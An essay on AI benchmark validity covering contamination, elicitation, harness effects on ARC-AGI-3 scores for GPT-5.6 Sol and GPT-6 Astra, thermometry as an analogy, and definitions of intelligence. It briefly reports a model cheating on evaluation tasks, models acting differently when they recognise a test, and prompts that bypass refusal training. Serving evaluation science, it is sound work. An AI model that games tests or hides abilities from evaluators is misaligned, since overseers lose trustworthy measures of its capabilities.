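Suppose model A's true ability is 70 and model B's is 66. If familiarity with the test adds 15 points to both scores, they become 85 and 81, and A is still ahead by four. If only B's developer has trained on similar questions, the scores are 70 and 81, and B wrongly ranks first. Rankings therefore stay correct when inflation affects all the models about equally, but not when a weaker model's score is inflated more than a stronger one's by more than the difference in their abilities.

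ImageNet came close to the favourable case. Researchers compared designs trained on the same pictures, so none had an advantage from its training data. The ImageNot result is also about which design learns best when each is retrained. But someone choosing a language model is comparing finished products that developers have trained on different collections of text, much of it undisclosed.

Researchers also don't fully understand why rankings hold up even on ImageNet. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, another page from the institute, describes it as unclear why a benchmark should keep ranking models reliably after so many researchers have used it to make small improvements.

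### Giving every model the same training

Hardt's group has tried to recreate the favourable case for language models with a method called train-before-test, in which every model gets the same training on a task before it is tested. If one model did well only because it had seen many similar questions, this training should remove most of its advantage.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained models on a set of examples for each benchmark before testing them, and much of the apparent gap between newer and older models disappeared. Zhang and colleagues found that rankings often differed substantially between related benchmarks, but became more consistent when models had this kind of training first. This supports Hardt's defence only in part, because the rankings people usually see come from models tested without that training.

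Choosing the practice material is difficult. The official practice questions for MMLU mostly test reading comprehension, not academic subjects. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) reports that a model's accuracy on one set of mathematics problems varied by more than 16 percentage points depending on which dataset it had practised on.

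One proposed method needs only one labelled example. Reinforcement learning on that example teaches a model the format of the task. The model then attempts the benchmark's questions many times without seeing the correct answers, and is rewarded for agreeing with its own most common answer. Two mathematics benchmarks ranked the models very differently before this training, but their rankings were much closer afterwards.

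Wang and Heckel then compared models given extra training in mathematical reasoning with their base models. In published results for one 7-billion-parameter model, the versions with extra training led the base model by an average of 27 percentage points. After all the models were trained on practice problems, this lead almost disappeared. The researchers concluded that many reported gains in reasoning came from familiarity with the task.

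The result could also mean that the base model learned during the practice what the other versions had learned earlier, since the practice is itself reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. To check that models were not just learning particular questions, Wang and Heckel let them practise on half of a benchmark and tested them on the other half, where they did almost as well. But this doesn't show whether the practice revealed an ability or created one. The result is also mainly about small models from one family. Some versions trained on the output of a stronger model kept a lead, which suggests that equal practice does not erase every difference.

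Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Hardt considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, and quotes him calling them "the mistake that made machine learning".

### Which claims a stable ranking supports

A ranking that stays the same on fresh problems is good evidence about which model will do better on more problems of the same kind. If it also stays the same on different benchmarks after the models have had equal practice, the evidence extends to a wider range of tasks. Such evidence is often enough for a researcher choosing between two training methods, or for a buyer whose work resembles the tests.

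The buyer should still check how the benchmark's creators chose its tasks. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) warned that the choice of tasks can favour some kinds of model over others, especially when a benchmark reports one average. Suppose model A scores 90 on a programming task and 60 on a writing task, while model B scores 70 and 78. A leads by 75 to 74 on average. If the creators add a second writing task where each model repeats its writing score, B leads by about 75 to 70, although neither model has changed.

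A ranking of models, even a consistent one, doesn't establish which trait is being measured. BBQ accuracy might put models in the same order on every new set of questions but mainly reflect how carefully they read rather than how socially biased they are.

A ranking also doesn't show how large a difference is. The order of the models on SWE-bench Pro could be correct even if much of the rise from 23.3% to 80.3% came from memorization and lenient tests. Contamination and broken tasks distort the sizes of the gains, which we need to know to tell how fast programming ability is improving. For a similar reason, Hardt thinks skewed scores are especially misleading in comparisons between people and machines. A person who takes the same test has usually not read thousands of discussions of its questions.

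Safety decisions often depend on whether a model has passed a fixed level of ability, and a model can rank first whether or not it has passed that level. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, partly because it did not seem far ahead of other leading models. That comparison is useful only if evaluators already know the other models are safely below the threshold.

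## Having a capability and showing it on a test

Leaked answers and lenient tests make a model look more able than it is. Scores can also be too low, as when SWE-bench's hidden tests rejected a correct repair because it used a different function name. Underestimates are more worrying when checking whether a model has passed a danger threshold, because the model may have the ability and still fail the test. If a model can have an ability that its score doesn't show, we need to explain what it means to have one.

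### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, how the speaker uses it on a particular occasion. Tired people, for example, can make mistakes in grammar they know. Cognitive scientists have since applied the distinction to other abilities. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bilingual person who uses their second language only when they have to. Someone who had heard them speak only their first language would underestimate their language ability.

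*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) draws on psychologist Chaz Firestone's 2020 argument about comparing humans with machines. The same test conditions can hold back one test-taker more than another, so identical conditions don't guarantee a fair comparison. If an examiner presented a picture puzzle as a table of 4,096 colour codes, most people would do badly, and their scores would be weak evidence of how well they solve picture puzzles.

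The distinction between having an ability and showing it doesn't determine which failures to excuse. Someone who believes a model has an ability could blame every failure on performance rather than a lack of ability, so the claim that the ability exists is only meaningful if some results would count against it.

### What it means for a model to "try"

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin imagine a man called Kevin who sorts Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. He may fail in a badly lit room despite having the ability. He may also succeed without it, for example because he has seen all these vases before and memorised their labels.

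According to an old philosophical analysis, a person can do something if they would succeed by trying. Harding and Sharadin adapt this to models, proposing that a model can do X if, under some background conditions, such as a prompt and a set of software settings, it reliably succeeds at X whenever it "tries" to. They count a model as trying to add if addition explains its output better than any other activity does, which doesn't require the model to have a will.

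They suggest a behavioural test for this. The output should change when the question changes in a way that matters to the task, and otherwise stay the same. Suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" If it is adding, it should answer 58 when 24 replaces 23, and still answer 57 when asked for "the sum of 23 and 34".

These two checks would not distinguish addition from multiplication, because a model that multiplied would also respond to the numbers and ignore the wording. Evaluators therefore need to find changes for which the rival explanations predict different answers. Replacing 23 + 34 with 24 + 33 keeps the sum at 57 but raises the product from 782 to 792. The test can also count a model as adding when its answers are wrong. For example, a model that always leaves out the carry will answer 52 to 27 + 35, but addition done badly may still be the best explanation of its answers.

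Suppose a user tells the model to output a random whole number from 50 to 60, whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model has one chance in 11 of answering 57. Under this analysis, a correct answer wouldn't be evidence that the model can add, because rewording the question would usually produce a different number. If the question were reworded five times, the chance of getting 57 again on all five rewordings would be (1/11)⁵, or about one in 160,000.

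Success through a rule of thumb is harder to spot than luck because it is repeatable. Harding and Sharadin cite a 2019 study in which McCoy and colleagues examined BERT, an early language model that did well on tests of whether one statement follows from others. Three simple rules, such as answering yes if the statements shared enough words, explained much of its success. BERT did worse on examples the researchers wrote so that these rules would give the wrong answer.

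The answer format causes a different problem. If a model answers "fifty-seven" and the marking program accepts only "57", the model gets no marks, even though it passes the test for trying because it responds to the numbers and ignores the wording. Under the analysis, the model still counts as able to add if some other prompt, perhaps one that asks for digits, leads to answers that the program accepts. If no prompt does, the analysis gives the false result that the model can't add, because it takes the marking rule as given. The evaluator therefore has to correct the marking rule first. Harding and Sharadin mention a similar case from 2023, when GPT-4 seemed to have become worse at a programming task after an update. It had made a superficial change to the format of its code that the marking method didn't allow for.

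To apply the analysis, evaluators discard the outputs that fail the test for trying and calculate the success rate on the rest. This rate is misleading if most of the discarded outputs were answers to hard problems. The same risk arose when METR discarded the attempts in which GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated. Harding and Sharadin therefore advise caution about models that try on only a narrow range of questions.

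Models trained to refuse harmful requests raise a further difficulty. Harding and Sharadin think this training mostly leaves the ability to write hate speech intact and makes models less likely to try. Their evidence is that a little further training removes the refusals and that some unusual prompts bypass them. But suppose the training worked so well that no prompt ever produced an attempt. Most people would then say that the model had lost the ability, but the analysis seems to imply that the model still has it, because it would succeed if it tried.

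They reply that the analysis could also require the relevant action to be available to the model, and they measure availability by the probability that the model produces a suitable output. This makes ability a matter of degree. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million attempts, a single user can treat the model as unable to produce one, but a company that handles ten million such requests should expect about ten.

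### Performance over a stated range

A simpler definition leaves out trying. Let *Q* be a set of questions, *B* a set of test conditions and *r* a pass mark. The model has the capability if, for at least one condition *b* in *B*,

(share of *Q* that the model answers correctly under *b*) ≥ *r*.

An evaluator can observe everything in this definition, and two evaluators who use the same *Q*, *B* and *r* can check each other's results. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists what evaluators should report about the conditions: the exact model, how they accessed it, which settings and tools they used, and how much computation they allowed. The choice of prompts also matters, because the same question can be put into many different prompts.

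The drawback is that whether a model has the capability then depends on the chosen range, *B*. Suppose the pass mark is 80% and *B* contains one prompt, on which the model scores 60%. If someone adds a second prompt on which it scores 85%, the model now counts as having the capability, although nothing about it has changed. Adding conditions can give a model a capability but never take one away, so a finding that a model can't do something always depends on how far the evaluators searched.

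Searching many prompts for the highest score also selects partly for luck, as picking the highest scorer among 100 models does. The evaluator can avoid overstating the result by choosing the prompt on one set of problems and reporting its score on another.

Harding and Sharadin's main objection is that this definition gives credit for memorised answers, but that isn't always a fault. If Kevin works for an auctioneer who handles only vases Kevin has already seen, his score on those vases is the right evidence. But a museum that buys newly discovered vases needs to know whether he can judge ones he has never seen.

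The two definitions are closer than they appear. An evaluator tests for trying by asking the model more questions, with the numbers or the wording changed, and could include those questions in *Q*. Harding and Sharadin add a way to choose the questions. The evaluator looks for other explanations of the model's success, then asks questions that the model would fail if those explanations were correct. No finite list of questions rules out every alternative, so Harding and Sharadin accept that evaluators may also have to examine what happens inside the model.

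### Abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out

Language models did poorly on many BIG-Bench tasks, but other researchers raised the scores substantially just by prompting the models to write out their reasoning in steps. Park and colleagues cite this as a sign that the models already had the ability. They investigated this directly with much smaller models, which they could examine at every stage of training.

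Researchers trained image generators on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then requested small blue circles, which were not in the training pictures. They specified the colour and size as numbers. A separate program judged whether the resulting pictures matched the request. The researchers repeated the training five times and tested copies of each generator saved along the way.

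With ordinary requests, some of the five generators produced small blue circles almost every time after about 8,000 training steps, while others failed to. Park and colleagues then tried exaggerating the request by asking for a stronger blue than usual. They also tried adding or subtracting the component for a property such as blueness inside the generator. Both methods worked consistently in all five runs from about 6,000 steps, but not before. So for roughly 2,000 steps, the generators could make the pictures but ordinary requests didn't produce them.

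A further experiment suggests that the later training improved the part of the generator that interprets requests. Park and colleagues took that part from a fully trained generator and put it into earlier copies. Ordinary requests then began to work at about the same point in training as the two special methods had. In a test on photographs of celebrities, a generator never learned to produce women with hats when asked, even after two million training steps, but the researchers could get such pictures by intervening inside it.

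These methods failed on the earlier copies of the generator, so the generator itself must have changed at around 6,000 steps. The methods may still supply part of the ability rather than only reveal it, because someone who turns up the blue is doing some of the generator's work. Park and colleagues propose that generative models in general have hidden capabilities of this kind. Their evidence comes mostly from simple coloured shapes, and they acknowledge that the claim needs more study on real data.

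It is harder to tell whether an evaluator has revealed an ability or supplied it when the subject is a language model, because evaluators often use further training to bring out what a model can do. Harding and Sharadin suggest looking at how much further training is needed. If it takes only a tiny fraction of the original training computation, the model probably had the ability already, and the amount required could serve as a measure of how hard the ability is to elicit. No obvious amount marks the point where revealing an ability becomes teaching it. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so even a good prompt can produce unrepresentative results.

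### What ARC-AGI-3 asks a model to remember

A language model that plays a game or repairs software needs other software, called a harness, to pass on its moves and return the results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) describes such a system as the sum of a language model and a harness. The harness also determines what the model can see of its own past, which has made a very large difference on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3.

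ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games with several levels and no instructions. The test-taker has to discover the rules and the goal by making moves. The benchmark rests on François Chollet's view of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, so the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) bases the score on the number of moves. If the human baseline for a level is *h* moves and the model takes *a*, its score for the level is

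min(1.15, *h*/*a*)².

A model that takes 100 moves where the baseline is 10 scores 1%. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a model can score 67% by finishing the first four at human efficiency, or by finishing all five with about 22% more moves than the baseline.

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the foundation tested models with almost no surrounding software, and none of them reached 1%. It had also paid researchers to build harnesses around three public games, and then tested the harnesses on other games. On a version of one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one of these harnesses. On another game it scored 0.0% both ways. The foundation concluded that the games' format was not what limited the models, and that scores from specially built harnesses were a poor guide to general intelligence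 because the gains didn't carry over to unfamiliar games. The 97.1% is also weak evidence of the model's ability because the people who wrote the harness may have contributed part of the strategy.

GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the difficulty to memory. After each move, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning, the text it writes for itself before it answers. Once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. In July 2026, OpenAI changed the settings to keep the reasoning and to summarise long records instead of cutting them off, a method called compaction. The new settings contained no strategy for the games, but the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth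 as much text.

OpenAI ran this experiment on its own model and had an interest in a higher score. But it already uses both settings in its products, and the comparison involves a single model. The result is good evidence that the official harness understated how well GPT-5.6 Sol could learn these games.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra and reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in its launch announcement. The same day, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* published that score alongside another of 62.7%. Both come from the benchmark's semi-private games, which ARC Prize does not publish but has to send to the developers' servers during testing. Under the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and uses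 compaction, much like OpenAI's July experiment.

ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that affects how much the model reasons before it answers:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

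The two headline figures differ in effort as well as in harness: 62.7% was scored at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort. The gap between the harnesses is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. ARC Prize's testing policy is to use a single run for each score, so small differences within a column may be chance. For the same reason, the odd result that low effort did worse than none under the Standard harness may not mean much.

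ARC Prize treats the Standard figures as the comparable ones because every developer's model gets the same minimal interface. The Provider Adapter figures show how well a model does with the memory features its developer built. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including the site's own journalists, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

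That article's headline overstates the case, however. GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only 38.3% with the same two memory features, so the harness alone can't account for Astra's score. That earlier result was on the public games, and ARC Prize's documents are inconsistent about whether those are easier or harder than the semi-private ones, but a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain a gap of about 60 points. The 62.7% doesn't measure the model alone either, because it was obtained with the Standard harness.

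Measurement invariance requires that models of equal ability have equal expected scores, and giving every model the same harness doesn't guarantee this. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view. A model trained to keep detailed visible notes might lose much less under the Standard harness, and could then rank above a model that learns the games better. This is Firestone's point about identical conditions. Harding and Sharadin would instead compare models under whichever conditions suit each one best, excluding conditions that give away the answers.

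The comparison with people raises the same problem. ARC Prize's policy is to test humans and AI systems under the same procedure as far as possible. But people taking the test remember what they were thinking a moment ago, while a model under the Standard harness loses its private reasoning after every move. The Provider Adapter is closer to the human test in this respect. Using it at maximum effort, Astra took fewer moves than the human baseline on 96.0% of the levels. ARC Prize replies that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games from its own notes. That is reasonable if deciding what to write down is part of the ability being tested. If the ability is only learning an unfamiliar game, losing the reasoning is more like the bad lighting in Kevin's room.

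So "the model's capability" doesn't refer to either figure until someone says which ability they mean and under what conditions. On Harding and Sharadin's analysis, the Provider Adapter result is enough to establish that Astra can solve games of this kind. They identify a model with its parameters and architecture and treat the rest as background conditions, and under the Provider Adapter condition Astra succeeds almost every time without game-specific help. The 62.7% result shows how much that success depends on its memory. The Provider Adapter result is more relevant to a company that will run Astra with its reasoning preserved, and the 62.7% to a researcher who wants to know how well models perform when relying on their own notes.

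Harding and Sharadin also say that a feature of the software that stays fixed in every test is best counted as part of the model. If Astra were available only with the Provider Adapter, people would probably stop distinguishing the two and call 99.9% the model's score.

### Why failure is weaker evidence than success

One genuine and reliable success is enough to show that a model has an ability under the conditions of the test, but a failure shows only that the ability didn't appear under the conditions the evaluators tried. To conclude that the model lacks the ability, they also have to believe that their elicitation would have brought it out if it existed.

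Some arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a model has or lacks an ability, and let *e* be the chance that the test would bring the ability out if the model had it. Assuming that a model without the ability always fails, the chance that a model has the ability despite failing is

(1 − *e*) / (2 − *e*).

If *e*, the chance that a model with the ability passes the test, is 0.9, a failure lowers the evaluator's estimate that the model has the ability from 50% to about 9%. If *e* is 0.5, the estimate falls only to 33%. A pass is more informative, but it also needs checking. If one in ten models without the ability would pass by memorising answers or cheating, then with *e* at 0.5 a pass raises the estimate from 50% to 83%.

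Nobody can observe *e*, so evaluators judge it by proxies. One proxy is whether the score has stopped rising as they try harder, but this can mislead badly. In the table for Astra, the score on the Standard harness rose from 54.8% to 59.3% and then 62.7% as effort increased. An evaluator who used only that harness could easily have concluded that the model was near its limit, yet changing what the model remembered raised the score to 98.6%. Evaluators can also check that the test conditions match those of the finished product. That would have exposed the problem here, but it doesn't help with abilities that a product is designed to suppress.

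Developers' incentives can also distort these proxies. A developer that wants to announce a high score has a reason to try many harnesses, while one whose model would be restricted if it showed a dangerous ability has a reason to stop early. If developers had to publish the prompts, settings and computing time they used in each search, outsiders could compare their effort. But a developer could pad that record by trying a thousand variations of the same prompt.

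## Measuring the quantity by what it is

Evaluators infer a model's ability from its scores, then use more proxies to judge whether they tried hard enough to bring it out. Physicists once had a similar problem with temperature. They could see a liquid expand as it warmed, but they couldn't observe the temperature itself, and different liquids gave different readings. Today they can measure temperature without calibrating their instrument against another thermometer.

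### Testing a thermometer without knowing the temperature

A temperature scale needs fixed points, which were hard to establish. When the Royal Society set up a committee on thermometers in 1776, even the best ones differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water. *How scientists made temperature measurable*, Granados Mateo's essay on the philosopher Hasok Chang's history of thermometry, describes how Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to drive out the dissolved air. The water then reached 112.2°C before it boiled. Steam at a standard pressure proved a steadier reference than the boiling water.

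Thermometers that agree at two fixed points can disagree between them. If mercury, alcohol and water thermometers are each marked at 0 and 100 and divided into equal degrees, the alcohol reads 44 and the water 26 when the mercury reads 50, according to NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book. To infer the temperature *X* from the volume *Y* of a liquid, a physicist needs the law *X* = *f*(*Y*). But testing that law requires values of *X*, which only a trustworthy thermometer could provide.

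De Luc tried to avoid this circularity in 1772 by mixing hot and cold water. Equal amounts of water at 0 and 100 degrees should give a mixture at 50, and his mercury thermometer read 48.7. In a mixture that should have been at 40 degrees, the mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol thermometer 33.7 and the water thermometer 19.2, so he preferred mercury. His calculation assumed that warming water by one degree always takes the same amount of heat. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they were cooler. Nobody could choose between these theories without a thermometer they already trusted.

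In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault tested only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers failed, because the glass also expands and different kinds of glass expand differently. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass read 354°C. Two thermometers filled with air at different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C.

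This test needed hardly any theory of heat, only the assumption that a real property can't have two values in the same situation. But it couldn't show that air expands evenly with temperature, as NYU's notes on a later chapter point out. If air expanded faster at high temperatures than at low ones, all the air thermometers would still agree. Item response theory has the same limitation, since a tester can stretch the ability scale without changing any predicted score. Regnault's test also couldn't have decided between two types of thermometer that were each consistent but disagreed with each other.

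### A definition that refers to no substance

In *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* (1848), William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, praised Regnault's work but called the air scale arbitrary because it depended on the behaviour of one substance. He found an alternative in Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines, which produce work as heat passes through them from a hot body to a cold one. Carnot had argued that the work a perfect engine gets from a given quantity of heat depends only on the temperatures of the two bodies, not on whether the engine contains steam or air.

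The modern version of the argument starts with a perfect engine, which can run backwards, using work to return heat to the hot body. If one perfect engine got more work than another from the same heat, it could drive the other backwards to return all that heat and still have work left over. The pair would then produce work just by cooling the cold body, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics.

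William Thomson therefore proposed a scale on which a unit of heat falling by one degree produces the same work at any temperature. At the time he thought that heat probably couldn't turn into work. James Joule's experiments showed that it does, and in 1854 Thomson adopted a new definition, in which the ratio of two temperatures equals the ratio of the heat taken in to the heat given out:

*T*₁ / *T*₂ = *Q*₁ / *Q*₂.

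If a perfect engine takes in 400 units of heat and gives out 300, the temperatures of its heat source and heat sink are in the ratio 4 to 3, whatever working substance the engine uses.

Nobody could build a perfect engine, so the definition still needed an instrument. Thomson argued that a thermometer containing an ideal gas would show temperature as he defined it, and he and Joule estimated how far real gases depart from the ideal by measuring how much they cool when forced through a porous plug. These measurements also needed a thermometer, but this circularity caused little error because the correction was small. For example, a 1% error in a correction of 0.3 degrees is only 0.003 degrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, Chang calls this process "epistemic iteration": scientists use an existing standard to develop a better one and then correct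 the original.

Statistical mechanics later connected temperature to the motion of molecules. Until 2019 the kelvin was still a fraction of the temperature at which ice, water and vapour coexist. LNE, the French metrology institute, explains that a universal definition had to avoid depending on a particular body such as water. The new definition fixes the Boltzmann constant, *k*, which converts temperature into thermal energy. According to BIPM's *Mise en pratique for the definition of the kelvin in the SI* (2019), the international guide to putting the definition into practice, one method uses the speed of sound, *u*, in a gas:

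*u*² = *γkT* / *m*.

Here *m* is the average mass of a molecule and *γ* is a ratio of two heat capacities, which is 5/3 for an ideal gas of single atoms. If sound travels through argon at 308 metres per second, the argon is at about 273 kelvin. A physicist can find the speed from lengths and frequencies, so this method doesn't require another thermometer. Neither does measuring temperature from the light of a hot cavity.

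Theory thus gave an independent test of the instruments. If a manufacturer prints every thermometer's scale five degrees too high, the thermometers will agree perfectly with one another, as the four coached tests did, but measuring the speed of sound will reveal the error. Theory also gave a reason for the spacing of the degrees, and it predicts how far a real gas will depart from an ideal one.

Most thermometers still measure temperature by proxy. BIPM notes that the direct methods are usually slow and complicated, so laboratories mostly use an agreed scale that assigns fixed temperatures to certain melting and freezing points. These temperatures stay the same while the scale is in force, even if later research shows they are slightly wrong. This causes little trouble because physicists can estimate the error.

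### Legg and Hutter's formula

A definition of intelligence that didn't depend on any particular test might do for benchmarks what Carnot's engine did for thermometers. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reviewed psychologists' definitions and concluded that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula:

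Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every environment *μ* in *E*.

The agent *π* is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action after any history of actions, observations and rewards. An environment *μ* gives the probability of each next observation and reward after any such history. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which can't exceed 1.

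For example, suppose someone tosses two fair coins in each round and the agent guesses the number of heads. If a correct guess in round *i* earns a reward of 1/2ⁱ, the total reward can't exceed 1. An agent that always guesses one head has a value of 0.5, and one that always guesses zero heads has a value of 0.25. If the coins might be biased, an agent that learns from the results could do better than either.

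*E* contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward stays within the limit. There are infinitely many, so they can't all count equally. *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the polynomial 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits and gives 58. Because simpler environments have more weight, agents that expect simple patterns score higher.

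*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to decision-making across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weights have a large effect. Suppose there were only three environments, with shortest programs of 3, 5 and 10 bits. An agent that earns 0.9 in the simplest and 0.1 in the other two would score 0.116, while one that earns 0.5 in the simplest and 0.9 in the other two would score 0.092. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that nearly all environments need more than 100 bits, yet those that need 100 or fewer almost completely determine an agent's score.

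The formula is also impossible to compute. Proving that a program is the shortest one for an environment requires knowing what every shorter program does, and no general method can determine whether a program will ever finish. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) acknowledges that this makes it hard to build a practical test from the formula. Any such test has to use a finite number of environments and stop each one after a limited time.

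A more serious problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in, which the formula sets through its choice of reference machine. Legg and Hutter reply that changing the machine changes every length by at most a fixed number of bits, which is small for reasonable machines. But a few bits can reverse a ranking. Suppose one environment gives a reward of 1 only for pressing left, another gives the same reward only for pressing right, and their shortest programs are 10 and 15 bits long. If these were the only two environments, an agent that always presses left would score 32 times as much as one that always presses right, and a machine that swapped the two lengths would reverse their scores.

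*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) concludes that this kind of intelligence is "entirely subjective", and shows that some choices of machine make AIXI, the theoretical agent designed to maximise the formula, behave very badly. The choice matters less for pure prediction, where it changes the number of errors by at most a constant. A predictor sees what comes next whether or not it guessed correctly, but an agent that wrongly expects an action to be disastrous may never try it, and so never learn that it was wrong. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers ways to pick out a natural machine, such as requiring that a short program on another machine can simulate it, but each of these needs another machine as the standard.

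The reference machine therefore has the same role as the air in Regnault's thermometer, and nobody has found an equivalent of Carnot's argument to remove it. Unlike most benchmarks, though, the formula specifies the full range of tasks and how much each should count, once someone has chosen a machine. An evaluator could feed random programs to the machine and use the resulting environments as a test. With 10,000 of them, the standard error of the average reward would be at most 0.005. A developer who trained a model on such environments, without knowing which ones the evaluator would draw, would mostly raise the quantity the test samples. But that quantity would still be a proxy for the reasoning a school or a laboratory wants, unless success in random environments correlates with success in their work.

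### Chollet's definition and the ARC tests

François Chollet's definition, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), concerns how efficiently a system acquires skills, because a developer can buy skill at any one task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Leaving out the weights and averages, his measure for a system that reaches a given level of skill at a task is

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

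Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the training examples don't supply. Priors are the relevant information a system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it gets while learning. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a difficulty of 0.6, so they score equally on a test of skill alone. Both start with 20 units of prior information, but one needs 10 units of experience and the other needs 280. Their efficiencies are then 0.6/30 = 0.02 and 0.6/300 = 0.002.

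Chollet defines these quantities by the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute them exactly and they too depend on a reference machine. The test he published with the definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), is therefore designed to keep the ratio's denominator small rather than to calculate the ratio. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to require only basic knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as counting and the idea of an object. If the puzzles are also unfamiliar, a high score should reflect efficient learning.

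Language models did poorly on ARC for several years. In December 2024 a version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on a semi-private set, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained the model on about three-quarters of the public training puzzles. This was legitimate, since ARC's creators had published those puzzles for training, but it means the model had more to draw on than the few examples in each test puzzle. ARC Prize released a harder second version in 2025, and then ARC-AGI-3, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the harness.

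ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to measuring efficiency because its score depends on the number of moves. But that number reflects only the experience a model gets during the game. Chollet's ratio would also include everything relevant that the model learned in training, and outsiders don't know how much that was. If a developer trained a model on thousands of invented games, the model might need very few moves in a new one. Astra's result is good evidence that the model learns games of this kind in few moves, but it provides little information about Chollet's ratio because it leaves out what the model learned in training, which is the largest term in the denominator.

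### The dispute in Nature

The definition can decide what the same results are evidence of. In February 2026 the journal Nature published an argument by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that the evidence is clear. They concluded that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are now generally intelligent, in a passage quoted by Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

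They think people should judge machines as they judge one another, by accumulating evidence instead of relying on a single test. Erika Johnson's account for the University of California lists three levels of evidence. The first includes basic literacy and ordinary conversation. The second includes gold medals at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They argue that leading language models meet the first two, and that we don't ask people to meet the third, since few can.

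*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus's reply in *Nature*, answers that this confuses performance on well-known tasks with intelligence. They say "artificial general intelligence" originally meant flexible competence in a wide range of unfamiliar situations, and cite Legg and Hutter's definition as an example. They also say that developers increasingly train models on benchmarks or similar material, and that the models then do worse in settings that differ only modestly from the tests.

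Their other main argument is that the same behaviour can have different causes. Pigeons trained to pick out photographs containing people can also do so with new ones, but this doesn't show that they reason abstractly. In a study of how people and language models rate the reliability of news sources, the final ratings often matched. But people became less confident when the evidence was weak or conflicting, while the models tended to stay confident.

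The argument about unfamiliar situations is the stronger of the two, because a list of achievements doesn't show how a model will do outside the list, and researchers can test this by changing the tasks and seeing whether the scores fall. The argument about causes fits badly with Legg and Hutter's definition, which Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite, because its formula counts only the rewards an agent earns, however the agent works inside. On that definition, a pigeon that did well in enough environments would be intelligent. The news study does support Quattrociocchi and colleagues in another way, because misplaced confidence is behaviour and would reduce an agent's reward in many environments.

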